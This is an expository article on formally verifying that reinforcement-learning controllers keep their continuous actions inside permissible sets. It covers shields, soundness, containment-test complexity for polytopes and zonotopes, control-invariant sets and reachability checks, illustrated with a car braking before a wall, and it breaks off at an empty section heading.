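# Formally verifying that an agent's actions stay inside a permissible region of a continuous action space

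## What does it mean to check that an action is permissible?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system obeys a stated rule in every case the rule covers, including those nobody has tried. For an agent that steers, pushes or brakes, the rule is that every command it sends to its motors has to stay inside a region its designers count as permissible.

Most recent work concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward that marks good and bad outcomes. This training produces capable controllers but doesn't guarantee what they will do. A designer can penalise unsafe actions during training, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent may take an unsafe action even after it has stopped exploring and takes only the actions it rates best. In *Realizable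 Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot to find its way among obstacles with a laser range sensor. It reached its target in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%. More training might reduce the collision rate, but a low rate in trials does not prove that collisions cannot happen.

The *state* s is the set of quantities that describe the agent and its surroundings at one moment. For a car approaching a wall, distance and speed are enough. An *action* a is the vector of real numbers that the agent sends to its actuators at one control step. The car's action is a single number, its acceleration, while a robot arm might need seven. A *policy*, often a neural network, maps the state (or sensor readings of it) to an action, and the *dynamics* determine the next state from the current state and action. The *permissible set*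 A(s), also called the safe or admissible action set, contains the actions allowed in state s. It depends on the state because full throttle is safe a kilometre from the wall but not a metre from it. A *membership check* decides whether a given action lies in A(s).

If the agent had four possible moves, as in many grid-world games, the check could go through all four in advance and rule out the bad ones. Accelerations form a continuum, so the check can't go through them one by one. Allowing only a few chosen values would make that possible, but Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) note in *Excluding the Irrelevant* that discretizing a continuous action space can prevent an agent from learning the best policy. Testing a grid of values also doesn't prove anything about the values in between. A continuous space needs a condition on a, typically an inequality, that a computer can evaluate for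 whatever number the policy produces.

### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is 9.3 m from a wall and moving towards it at 9 m/s. Its controller can set any acceleration a from −5 m/s² (full braking) to 3 m/s², and holds it for 0.1 s before setting a new one. The rule is that after those 0.1 s, the car must still be able to stop before or at the wall.

During the 0.1 s the car covers 0.9 + 0.005a metres, and its speed becomes 9 + 0.1a. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from speed v needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop. From the new speed that comes to (9 + 0.1a)²/10, or 8.1 + 0.18a + 0.001a² metres. Adding the two distances gives the condition

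9.0 + 0.185a + 0.001a² ≤ 9.3

The two sides are equal at a ≈ 1.608. (The other root, near −187, is far outside the car's acceleration range.) The left side increases with a throughout that range, so every smaller acceleration in it also passes. Rounding the upper limit down for safety gives the permissible set [−5, 1.60].

With the wall 9.3 m away, an acceleration of 2 m/s² is within the actuator's limits but impermissible, because the car would need 9.374 m to stop. It would not hit anything during the 0.1 s in question, but even if it braked as hard as possible from then on, it would reach the wall at about 0.9 m/s. If the wall were 10 m away, the car could use its entire range of accelerations, since even the maximum of 3 m/s² needs only 9.564 m. Restricting the car to a grid of actions can rule out permissible ones. If it could choose only whole-number accelerations, it could choose nothing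 above 1 m/s² at 9.3 m, although 1.6 m/s² is permissible.

This reasoning is standard in proofs about vehicles. *Differential dynamic logic* is a formal language for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, and *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) uses it to model a car approaching a stoplight. The controller may not be able to react again for some time ε, so it may accelerate only if the car would still have room to brake after accelerating for all of ε. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) proves the same kind of guarantee for a driving module that compares the remaining distance with the minimum safe distance for one decision cycle. The module forwards a proposed acceleration if it passes this check and brakes otherwise. In one simulated run, it forwarded the proposed accelerations for 4.15 s and then braked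 at 5 m/s².

### What a check may get wrong

The car's condition is simple enough to solve by hand. For a quadrotor in gusty wind nobody can usually write down A(s) exactly, and the check has to work with something less. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, capture this with a *safety function* φ:

φ(s, a) = 1 if the pair (s, a) is verified safe, and 0 otherwise.

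The important word is "verified". A value of 0 covers two quite different cases, actions that really are unsafe and actions whose safety the method failed to establish. Three sets therefore sit one inside the other:

{a : φ(s, a) = 1} ⊆ A(s) ⊆ A

The outermost set, A, contains every action the actuators can carry out. For the car at 9.3 m, it is [−5, 3]. The permissible set A(s) ends at 1.6077…, but the verified set ends at 1.60 because the bound was rounded down. The check therefore rejects an acceleration of 1.605, even though it is permissible.

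Verifiers are designed to err toward rejecting safe actions. To evaluate φ, a verifier typically computes an *over-approximation* of the reachable states, which is a set large enough to contain every state the action could lead to, disturbances included. It accepts the action only if every state in this set is safe and leaves some verified action for the next step. Sometimes the set overlaps the unsafe zone only in states the system cannot reach, and the verifier rejects a good action. It cannot accept an unsafe action, because the set it checks contains every state the system could reach.

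A check is *sound* if, given its assumptions, it never accepts an impermissible action, and *complete* if it never rejects a permissible one. A sound check that rejects some permissible actions is *conservative*. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a check that rejects everything is sound but useless, and one that accepts everything is complete. It is harder to make a sound check that rejects few permissible actions. If the car's limit had been rounded to the nearest hundredth, 1.61, the check would have been unsound, though only by half a millimetre of stopping distance. In some settings, a check can be both sound and complete. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats decision problems where the transition probabilities are known only to lie within certain sets, and proves that its check admits all safe policies and no others.

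Soundness is defined "given its assumptions", so a sound check can approve an unsafe action if those assumptions are false. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, and they consider the approach inapplicable without one. Suppose the car's brakes deliver 4 m/s² on a wet road instead of 5 m/s². Stopping from 9 m/s then takes 10.1 m, so the car will hit the wall whatever it does, but the check still uses 5 m/s² and approves accelerations up to 1.60 m/s².

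### Three questions that sound alike

Saying that an agent's actions are verified can mean at least three things, which are easy to mistake for one another. Here, π(s) denotes the action that the policy π produces in state s.

- **One action.** Does this action a lie in A(s), for the state s the agent is in now?
- **A whole policy.** Does π(s) lie in A(s) for every state s in some region?
- **A way out.** Does A(s) contain at least one action, for every state s the agent can meet?

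Checking one action means testing whether a single point lies in the permissible region. With the car's inequality, this takes a few multiplications, and the check can run at every control step. The check does not depend on how the policy chose the action or whether the policy is any good.

Checking a whole policy requires a single proof that covers infinitely many states, because trials can only sample them. Suppose the car travels at 9 m/s and its policy proposes a = 2 at every distance from 9.3 to 10 m. A tester who tries 9.4 m, 9.5 m and so on up to 10 m finds nothing wrong, even though the proposed action is impermissible at every distance below 9.374 m. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, calls this kind of proof offline verification, as opposed to the online verification of single actions, and considers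 it infeasible for many tasks of autonomous vehicles. It would require determining every traffic situation that could occur, verifying the policy for all of them, and repeating the work after each policy update. The advantage of offline verification is that its result is known before deployment, whereas a run-time check can stop a bad action but cannot show beforehand how often the policy will propose one.

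The question about a way out is whether the rules can be obeyed at all. It has the logical form "for all states there exists an action" and does not involve the policy. For the car, full braking gives the shortest stopping distance, so A(s) is non-empty exactly when full braking suffices, that is, when v² ≤ 2bd, where v is the speed, b the braking limit and d the distance to the wall. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* gives the same inequality as the exact condition for a braking car to stay behind its stoplight. At 9 m/s the car needs 8.1 m to stop, so if it is 8 m from the wall, A(s) is empty and a sound check will reject every action.

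Whether a car that starts well can ever get into that position depends on how the rule was written. Suppose the rule had only said "do not touch the wall during the next 0.1 s". At 9 m/s and 1 m from the wall, this permits full acceleration, because the car covers just 0.915 m. One step later it has 8.5 cm left, it is doing 9.3 m/s, and even with full braking it needs more than 8.6 m to stop. The stopping rule excludes this, because it accepts an action only if full braking will still work at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues prove the general version by induction: if every accepted action leads only to safe states that themselves have an accepted action, then an agent that starts in such a state can continue safely to the end of the episode. (States with this property form what control theorists call a control-invariant set.)

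Dead ends are hard to spot by inspection when several rules apply at once, because together the rules can forbid every action. Kim and colleagues gave their navigation robot one rule against collisions and another against repeating an action in the same place within a set number of steps, which was meant to stop it going round in circles. When the robot stored its last 100 steps and the second rule sorted actions into coarse cells (a grid size of 3), it reached a state with no permissible action in 336 of 500 test episodes. At a grid size of 30, this happened in none of them. A formal check of the "for all, there exists" statement, which logicians call *realizability*, showed that this configuration still had dead ends that the 500 episodes hadn't reached.

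The realizability check becomes undecidable when rules can refer freely to earlier values of a variable, meaning that no procedure is certain to finish with a yes or a no. (A verifier that always finishes with an answer is also called complete, in a second, unrelated sense of the word.) Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the rules to cases where the relevant part of the next state follows directly from the present state and action. In an earlier version of the work, they concede that checking every state may be overly cautious, since an agent under such a check may never reach some of them.

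The three answers are only loosely connected. If a policy's actions are permissible throughout a region, then A(s) is non-empty throughout that region, because it contains π(s). The converse does not hold. At 9.3 m the car has many permissible actions, but a policy could still propose 2, which is not one of them. Showing that one action is permissible also doesn't show that the policy's next proposal is permissible.

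### From lists to continuous sets

The idea of monitoring a controller and overriding it when necessary predates its use in machine learning. *RECREG* (2026) names the Simplex architecture as a forerunner, in which a monitor hands control from a complex controller to a simple, trusted one. The word *shield* comes from work on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought it to reinforcement learning, for agents with a finite set of actions.

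Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield by treating a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment as a game, in which the environment makes the worst moves the model allows. An algorithm finds the states from which the agent can always avoid breaking the rule, and in each of these the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another such state. In one example, a valve lets up to 2 litres per second into a 100-litre water tank and must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, well before any problem is visible. They prove that, relative to the model, the check in the finite case is sound, because the shield enforces the rule, and complete, because it forbids an action only if the model allows that action to end in a violation. They also prove that the shield always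 leaves the agent at least one action.

The survey by Krasowski and colleagues lists a 2014 method by Akametalu and colleagues that already replaced unsafe actions in continuous state and action spaces, though it did not use the term "shield". In 2018 Fulton and Platzer used theorem proving for a cruise-control agent with a continuous state but a finite set of actions. Krasowski and colleagues proposed a way to confine a learning agent to a continuous set of verified actions, provided the set is a box with sides parallel to the axes, and Stolz and colleagues extended this to more general convex shapes. Kim and colleagues carried over to continuous actions the guarantee that some permissible action always remains.

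Work in 2026 has gone further in addressing systems whose exact dynamics are unknown. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns a statistical model of the dynamics and proves a lower bound on the probability that the agent respects its constraints at all times. In one mode, *RECREG* estimates the risk of an action directly from experience, without an explicit model.

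## How is a permissible region written down, and how hard is it to test against?

Two numbers were enough to describe the permissible set of the car facing a wall, because its action was a single acceleration. Most agents send several numbers at once, and the limits on them interact. For example, braking and cornering both use the limited grip of a car's tyres. Suppose the tyres can supply up to 5 m/s² of acceleration in any direction. If a₁ is the acceleration along the road and a₂ the acceleration across it, the permissible set is the disc a₁² + a₂² ≤ 25. The car may brake at 4 m/s² or corner at 4 m/s², but not both at once, because the combined acceleration would be 5.66 m/s².

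A designer can write down the disc exactly or replace it with a simpler shape. The simpler shape has to lie entirely inside the disc (an *inner approximation*), because otherwise the check would be unsound and accept some impermissible actions. (Reachable sets need the opposite, an over-approximation.) The largest square inside the disc covers 64% of its area, and a regular octagon with its corners on the circle covers 90%, so the octagon rejects fewer permissible actions.

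### Testing one action

These are the usual ways to describe a region, for an action a made up of n numbers:

| Form | Actions in the region | Test for one action |
|---|---|---|
| Box | lᵢ ≤ aᵢ ≤ uᵢ for each i | 2n comparisons |
| Polytope by inequalities | Ca ≤ d | one matrix product, then one comparison per row |
| Polytope by corners | a = λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ, with all λᵢ ≥ 0 and summing to 1 | a linear program |
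| Ellipsoid | (a − c)ᵀQ(a − c) ≤ 1 | about n² multiplications |
| Zonotope | a = c + Gβ, with every βⱼ between −1 and 1 | a linear program |
| Polynomial zonotope | the same, but with products and powers of the factors | a system of polynomial equations |
| Polynomial inequalities | p(a) ≤ 0 for each polynomial p | evaluate each polynomial |
| Logical combination | "and", "or" and "not" applied to the forms above | test each part, then combine |

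A box takes the least computation to test against. The test needs 14 comparisons for an arm with seven joints and 60 for a 30-dimensional action. But a box limits each number separately, so it can't express a limit that several numbers share, such as the tyres' grip. Stolz and colleagues give a quadrotor controlled by its thrusts as another example of coupled dimensions.

A polytope is a flat-sided convex body, such as the octagon. (A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) The octagon has eight sides and eight corners, and either list describes it completely. Testing an action against the sides means multiplying and comparing. Testing it against the corners means finding weights λᵢ that mix them into the given action. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which can be solved in polynomial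 time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length). Freund and Orlin (1985) point out in *On the Complexity of Four Polyhedral Set Containment Problems* that the advantage is reversed when maximising a linear function over the polytope, which is trivial from the corners but takes a linear program from the sides.

A zonotope is a cube that a linear map has stretched, slanted or flattened. The columns of G are its *generators*. For example, the centre (0, 0) and the generators (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) produce a hexagon. The action (3, −2) is inside it if there are factors between −1 and 1 with 2β₁ + β₃ = 3 and 2β₂ + β₃ = −2. The first equation forces β₃ to be at least 1, and the second forces it to be at most 0. No such factors exist, so the action lies outside. Kulmburg and Althoff, in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem*, test this in general with a linear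 program that makes the largest factor, in absolute value, as small as possible. The action is in the zonotope exactly when the result is at most 1. They report that the running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of generators.

Converting the zonotope into inequalities would make the test a matrix product, but the list of inequalities can be very long. Kulmburg and Althoff give the maximum number of faces for m generators in n dimensions as twice the binomial coefficient "m choose n − 1". A zonotope with 20 generators in seven dimensions takes 147 numbers to store and can have 77,520 faces.

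Polynomial zonotopes can bend, which makes them useful for nonlinear systems. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, use them to describe where a whole range of actions could take a system. The price is that even testing a single point can be very hard. Consider an old puzzle: can a list of whole numbers be split into two groups with the same sum? For 3, 5, 6 and 8 the answer is yes, because 3 + 8 = 5 + 6. Now take the polynomial zonotope of all points

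(α₁², α₂², α₃², α₄², 3α₁ + 5α₂ + 6α₃ + 8α₄), with every αᵢ between −1 and 1.

The point (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) is in the set only if every αᵢ is 1 or −1 and the signed numbers sum to zero, so testing this point solves the puzzle. The puzzle is NP-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. A polynomial-time method for solving it would prove P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

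Polynomial inequalities can also describe curved regions, and testing an action is again easy because it only requires plugging the action's values into the polynomials. The disc and the car's stopping rule can both be written with polynomials of degree 2. However, the number of terms grows with the dimension, and a polynomial of degree 4 in seven variables can have 330 terms.

### Testing a whole set

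Often the check has to cover a set of points instead of a single one. Motors don't execute commands exactly, so the real action lies somewhere in a small set around the command. A check that looks ahead also has to compare a set of reachable states with a set of safe ones. Both cases require testing whether a set X lies inside a set Y.

If inequalities describe Y, testing whether X lies inside Y is easy for the convex forms above. For each inequality, the test finds the point of X that comes closest to breaking it. When X is a zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, gₘ, the worst-case value for a row r of C is r·c + |r·g₁| + … + |r·gₘ|.

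Suppose instead that the corners of Y are known, and X is a box. Since Y is convex, it contains X exactly when it contains every corner of X, and testing each corner requires solving a linear program. A box for the seven-joint arm has 128 corners, so this is feasible. In 30 dimensions a box has 1,073,741,824 corners, although it can still be described with 60 numbers.

Freund and Orlin proved that no clever method avoids this blow-up in general, unless P = NP. They considered polytopes in both forms, along with balls, and classified all nine combinations:

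| Inner set X | Y by inequalities | Y by corners | Y a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| By inequalities | polynomial | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| By corners | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Ball | polynomial | co-NP-complete | polynomial |

"No" answers to problems in co-NP have short proofs, as "yes" answers do in NP. Here the proof is a single point of X outside Y. Such a point is quick to check, but finding one, or being certain that none exists, may be slow.

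The splitting puzzle illustrates the idea of Freund and Orlin's proof. Let X be the part of the cube with coordinates between −1 and 1 where −1 ≤ 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ + 8x₄ ≤ 1. At a corner of the cube the weighted sum is an even whole number, so the corner lies in X only if the sum is 0, which makes it a solution to the puzzle. Let Y be the set where |x₁| + |x₂| + |x₃| + |x₄| ≤ 4 − ε, a diamond-like body with just eight corners. Within the cube, the sum of absolute values reaches 4 only at the cube's corners, so for a small enough ε, Y contains all of X exactly when none of the cube's corners lie in X. Deciding whether X lies in Y therefore solves the puzzle. Freund and Orlin also show that a suitable ε never needs too many digits to write down.

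Kellner and Theobald (2014), in *Sum of Squares Certificates for Containment of H-polytopes in V-polytopes*, note that the problem remains co-NP-complete even when X is an ordinary cube and Y is a stretched or slanted version of the diamond. For any fixed dimension, it can be solved in polynomial time by listing all the corners, so the difficulty comes from the dimension growing.

Kulmburg and Althoff proved that deciding whether one zonotope contains another is also co-NP-complete, even though a short list of generators can describe a zonotope with many faces. They use a cube as the inner zonotope and look for the largest one that fits inside the outer zonotope. They construct the outer zonotope so that the size of this cube reveals how far a slanted box reaches from its centre, measured as the sum of the absolute coordinates. Earlier work had shown that this distance is NP-hard to compute.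 In their experiments, with twice as many generators as dimensions, checking every corner took 120 seconds in six dimensions. Computing the faces failed above ten dimensions, where it would have needed about 800 GB of memory.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) sharpened the result. Under a standard assumption about the hardness of logic problems, the running time must grow roughly like N to the power of the dimension, where N is the input size, so plain enumeration is close to the best possible. As the title suggests, the same limits apply to verifying neural networks.

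In practice one can settle for a test that is sometimes inconclusive. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) gives a sound but conservative linear-programming test for zonotopes. Kulmburg and Althoff offer a search for a point of X outside Y, which is better at refuting containment, and suggest running both. The search can't replace the linear program as a proof of safety, because finding no counterexample in 500 attempts doesn't prove that none exists. Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling*, give a fast randomised method that either finds a point of X outside Y or reports that X fits once Y is enlarged by a factor of order √(n/log n). They also show that no method can guarantee a better factor if it is limited to polynomially many checks of whether single points lie in Y.

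The way a set of states is written also affects how hard it is to check that, from every state in the set, some allowed action keeps the system inside it. *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* (Villanueva and Houska, 2026) settles this for systems whose next state is a linear function of the present state and action. The problem takes polynomial time if the set is given by its corners, but is co-NP-complete if the set is given by inequalities. With corners, it is enough to find a suitable action at each one, because any other state is a weighted average of corners, and the same weighted average of their actions works there.

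Testing whether a polynomial zonotope lies inside another set is hard even when that set is defined by a single linear inequality. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a polynomial zonotope touches a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. This holds even if the only nonlinear terms are products of two factors. The usual method encloses the polynomial zonotope in an ordinary zonotope and, if that is too coarse, splits the set and tries again. In one of their examples, the enclosure was still far from the true boundary after an hour, and they show that splitting can increase the error.

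### What solvers for real arithmetic can decide

All the forms in the first table are special cases of formulas built from polynomials, inequalities, "and", "or", "not" and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". In the 1940s Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides every such formula over the real numbers. It works by *quantifier elimination*, which rewrites a formula without its quantifiers. For example, "there is a braking rate b between 0 and 5 with v² ≤ 2bd", where v is the car's speed and d its distance from the wall, becomes v² ≤ 10d, which a controller can check directly.

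Tarski's procedure is too slow to be practical. *Lecture notes on complexity of quantifier elimination over the reals* (Vorobjov, 2021) compares later procedures by an exponent E, where the running time is roughly (number of polynomials × degree) to the power E. If that product is 10 and all hidden constants are 1, checking whether a seven-joint arm has a permissible action in one known state involves only "there exists" and takes about 10⁷ steps. Checking this for every value of six state variables puts a "for all" in front, which raises the exponent from 7 to 6 × 7 = 42. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition, a well-known method from the 1970s, has an exponent of 2¹³ = 8,192 for the same 13 variables. Each further alternation between "for all" and "there exists" multiplies the exponent again, so the running time is doubly exponential in the worst case. Vorobjov cites a lower bound by Davenport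 and Heintz that rules out much improvement, because the polynomials left after elimination can have enormous degrees.

General-purpose solvers implement such procedures. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) names Microsoft's Z3 and Redlog. These solvers are practical for formulas with few variables, like the car's.

Robots also involve angles, and adding the sine function to the theory of the reals makes it undecidable. If x can be any real number, sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is a whole number, and no algorithm can decide every question about polynomial equations in whole numbers. *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (2025) cites a proof that adding the exponential function instead keeps the theory decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true.

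There are two ways around the problem with sines. The first is to replace a joint's angle θ with s = tan(θ/2), which works if the joint can't make a full turn. Then cos θ = (1 − s²)/(1 + s²) and sin θ = 2s/(1 + s²), so the formula is polynomial again. The second is to accept a small numerical tolerance. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) requires every variable to have bounds and lets the solver answer either "unsat", meaning the formula has no solution, or "δ-sat", meaning it has one after a relaxation by at most δ. The problem is then decidable even with sines and exponentials, though still NP-complete.

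To check safety, we ask the solver for a violation, so an answer of "unsat" proves that none exists. For the car at 9.3 m, the query is whether any acceleration up to 1.60 m/s² would need more than 9.3 m. The worst case needs 9.2986 m. With δ = 0.001 the solver must answer "unsat", which proves the limit safe. With δ = 0.01 it may answer "δ-sat", because the margin is only 1.4 mm. That would be a false alarm, but an "unsat" answer is a valid proof however coarse the tolerance.

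### Regions that are not convex

Suppose a car has an obstacle straight ahead and can pass it on either side. Steering left or right is permissible, but the average of the two leads into the obstacle, so the permissible set is not convex. Kochdumper and colleagues note that safe action sets in continuous spaces often have complicated non-convex shapes. They write the condition for avoiding a flat-sided obstacle as an "or", since a point is outside the obstacle if it lies beyond at least one of its sides.

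Testing one action against such a rule still takes little computation. Five rectangular obstacles require evaluating 20 inequalities. But if a method needs a convex set, one side of each obstacle must be chosen, and there are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to do that, many of which may give an empty set. Each choice gives a convex inner approximation. The check remains sound, but in the steering example it would reject every action that passes on the other side, even if that side later turned out to be better.

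Simplifying a convex region also loses accuracy, and the loss grows with the dimension. The largest square in a disc covers 64% of it, but the largest box in a seven-dimensional ball covers only 3%. Finding the best approximation can also take a lot of computation. Gassmann and Althoff (2020) convert between ellipsoids and zonotopes, and note that exact methods for optimising the volume either don't exist or need a full list of the zonotope's faces or corners, so they use approximations that are faster to compute.

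Using several convex pieces recovers more of the region. In *Certified Polyhedral Decompositions of Collision-Free Configuration Space*, Dai, Amice and colleagues (2023) do this for the set of postures in which a robot arm touches nothing, which is the permissible set if the arm's action is a target posture. They use the tangent substitution and grow polytopes inside the collision-free set. For each polytope, they look for planes that separate the robot from the obstacles in every posture the polytope contains. To show that the planes do so, they prove that certain polynomials are never negative on the polytope. They write each polynomial as a sum of squares plus further sums of squares multiplied by the polytope's inequalities, an expression that can't be negative there. They can search for such expressions with convex optimisation.

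The method produced certified regions for arms with six and seven joints and for two-armed robots with 12. These regions cover only part of the collision-free set, so postures outside them may also be safe. Covering the whole set with as few convex pieces as possible is much harder. Dai and colleagues cite proofs that finding the smallest number of pieces is NP-hard, even in two or three dimensions with flat-sided obstacles, and that no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to that number unless P = NP.

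## How can a check account for what an action leads to later?

Designers usually know which states are unacceptable, such as those where the car touches the wall. They seldom start with a region of permissible actions, so they have to work out the limits on the action from those states. They have to look ahead because an action can do no harm at first and still make harm unavoidable, as accelerating at 2 m/s² does for the car 9.3 m from the wall. Althoff and Dolan, in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, call the resulting state an inevitable collision state, from which no control action can avoid a future collision.

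### Sets an agent can stay in

A set C of states is *control-invariant* if, from every state in C, some allowed action keeps the system in C. If there are disturbances, that action must do this for every value they can take within their bounds. An agent that starts in a control-invariant set of safe states can therefore stay safe forever.

If two sets are control-invariant, so is their union, since the agent can take whichever action keeps it in the set it is already in. The union of all control-invariant sets of safe states is therefore the largest such set. Without disturbances, it contains every state from which the agent can stay safe, because the states along any safe future form a control-invariant set. Harm is unavoidable from the safe states outside it.

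For the car, the safe states are those with distance d ≥ 0, and the largest control-invariant set inside them is d ≥ v²/2b, where v is the speed and b the braking limit. To see why, call m = d − v²/2b the car's margin. Under acceleration a, the margin changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b). This is zero under full braking and negative under any other action while the car is moving. A car with a margin of zero or more can preserve it by braking, and a car with a negative margin can never recover. (Control theorists call a function like m a barrier function.)

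A check can also use a smaller control-invariant set, such as the states from which the car could stop by braking at only 3 m/s². At 9 m/s, the car would then need 13.5 m of room instead of 8.1 m. This makes the check conservative, but it would still hold on a wet road where the brakes deliver 4 m/s².

For most systems, no simple formula gives the largest set, but a standard procedure exists for finding it. The procedure starts with all the safe states, removes those from which every action leads out of the set within one step, and repeats until a pass removes nothing. For the car at 9 m/s with steps of 0.1 s, the first pass removes all distances below 0.875 m, the second those below 1.7 m, and the eighteenth those below 8.1 m. Further passes change nothing at this speed. The intermediate sets are all too large, so stopping early gives an unsound check.

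Working outwards avoids that problem. The designer starts with a small control-invariant set, such as the states where the car stands still in front of the wall, and adds states from which some action leads safely into it. Each intermediate set is control-invariant, so stopping early only makes the check conservative. After ten steps of 0.1 s, for example, the set covers speeds up to 5 m/s. Kojchev, Klintberg and Fredriksson, in *A safety monitoring concept for fully automated driving*, do this kind of backward computation before the vehicle drives, because it usually takes too much computing power to do on the road, and then adapt the result to the current disturbances.

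Computation time also grows with the number of state variables. For Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which typically uses a grid over the state space, it grows exponentially. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends zonotopes for large systems because they make an inner approximation efficient to compute.

### Checking one step ahead

Given a control-invariant set C of safe states, the run-time check of a proposed action a goes as follows:

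1. Collect all the states the system may be in now, allowing for sensor error.
2. Compute an over-approximation of the states it could reach in one control step under a, for every disturbance within the bounds.
3. Accept a if this whole set lies in C. Otherwise, apply an action known to keep the system in C.

If the system could pass through an unsafe state between two control steps, the second stage also has to cover the time between them. Krasowski and colleagues used this kind of check in their experiments with a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor.

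Although the check covers only one step ahead, it keeps the agent in C indefinitely, which can be proved by induction. The agent starts in C. Suppose it is still in C at step k. If the check accepts the proposed action, the next state lies in the over-approximation, all of which is in C. If the check rejects the action, the substitute keeps the agent in C. Either way, the agent is in C at step k + 1.

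The proof holds only if disturbances stay within the assumed bounds at every step. One gust of wind that exceeds them can push the system out of C, where the proof no longer applies.

### Predicting to a safe ending

In traffic, the set C depends on where everyone else is and what they might do. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, argue that there are too many different situations to verify in advance, even after grouping similar ones. The alternative is to find, while driving, one complete way of staying safe:

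1. Predict the reachable states for the first step, using the proposed action.
2. Continue the prediction with a *fallback manoeuvre*, such as full braking, up to the end of a chosen horizon.
3. Accept the action if every predicted state is safe and the final ones all lie in a *safe terminal set*, where the agent can remain without further danger.

For the car, the terminal set can be the states where it is standing still in front of the wall. At 9.3 m and 9 m/s, the check accepts an acceleration of 1.6 m/s² and rejects 2 m/s², as the one-step check does with the largest control-invariant set.

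The agreement arises because, if a successful manoeuvre exists from one state, the rest of it is a successful manoeuvre from the next. The states where the prediction succeeds therefore form a control-invariant set. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* uses this fact to obtain such a set without writing it down explicitly. This requires more computation at run time, and a check that tries only one fallback manoeuvre may miss others that would have worked.

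Leaving out the terminal set makes the check unsound. Suppose the check predicted only 1 s ahead and tested only for contact with the wall. At 9.3 m it would accept one step of full acceleration at 3 m/s² followed by braking, because after 1 s the car is still 2.04 m from the wall. But by then the car is moving at 4.8 m/s and needs 2.30 m to stop. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, point out this limitation in the driving example of Kochdumper and colleagues, which guarantees collision avoidance only within the planning horizon.

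The induction now runs over plans instead of states. In Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, the car begins at a standstill and stays there until it has a verified plan. Each verified plan consists of the safe first part of the intended motion, followed by a fail-safe trajectory that ends in a safe state. In every planning cycle, the car tries to verify a new plan. If it succeeds, it switches to it; otherwise, it continues with the old plan, which still ends in a safe state.

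They start the fail-safe part as late as possible, so that the safety system interferes as little as it can. If the car drives towards the wall at a constant 9 m/s from 20 m away, it can continue for 11.9 m, or 1.32 s, before it has to brake.

The car keeps moving while a new plan is being verified, so Althoff and Dolan start each new plan from the point on the old one that the car will have reached when the check finishes.

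### One step of the computation

Both checks need reachable sets, and for a linear system these are easy to compute with zonotopes. Suppose the sensors place the car 11 m from the wall, give or take 0.1 m, at 9 m/s, give or take 0.2 m/s. The actual acceleration differs from the command a by an error w of up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction, which stays constant during the step. After 0.1 s the new distance and speed are

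d′ = d − 0.1v − 0.005(a + w)
v′ = v + 0.1(a + w)

The present states form a zonotope with centre (11, 9) and generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.2). For a = 1, the centre moves to (10.095, 9.1). The first generator stays the same, and the second becomes (−0.02, 0.2) because a faster car also ends up closer to the wall. The disturbance adds a third generator, (−0.0025, 0.05). This is a Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of another. For zonotopes, it only requires putting their generators in one list.

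The resulting hexagon of possible states has to lie in a control-invariant set. Because of the error w, full braking is only certain to deliver 4.5 m/s², so the set is d ≥ v²/9. This set is convex, so checking the hexagon's corners is enough. At the worst corner, the car has 9.97 m left, is moving at 9.35 m/s and needs 9.71 m to stop, so the check accepts the action. For a = 3, the car could have 9.96 m left and need 10.13 m, so the check rejects that action. With perfect sensors and brakes, the car would need only 8.65 m after the same action.

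### How errors build up

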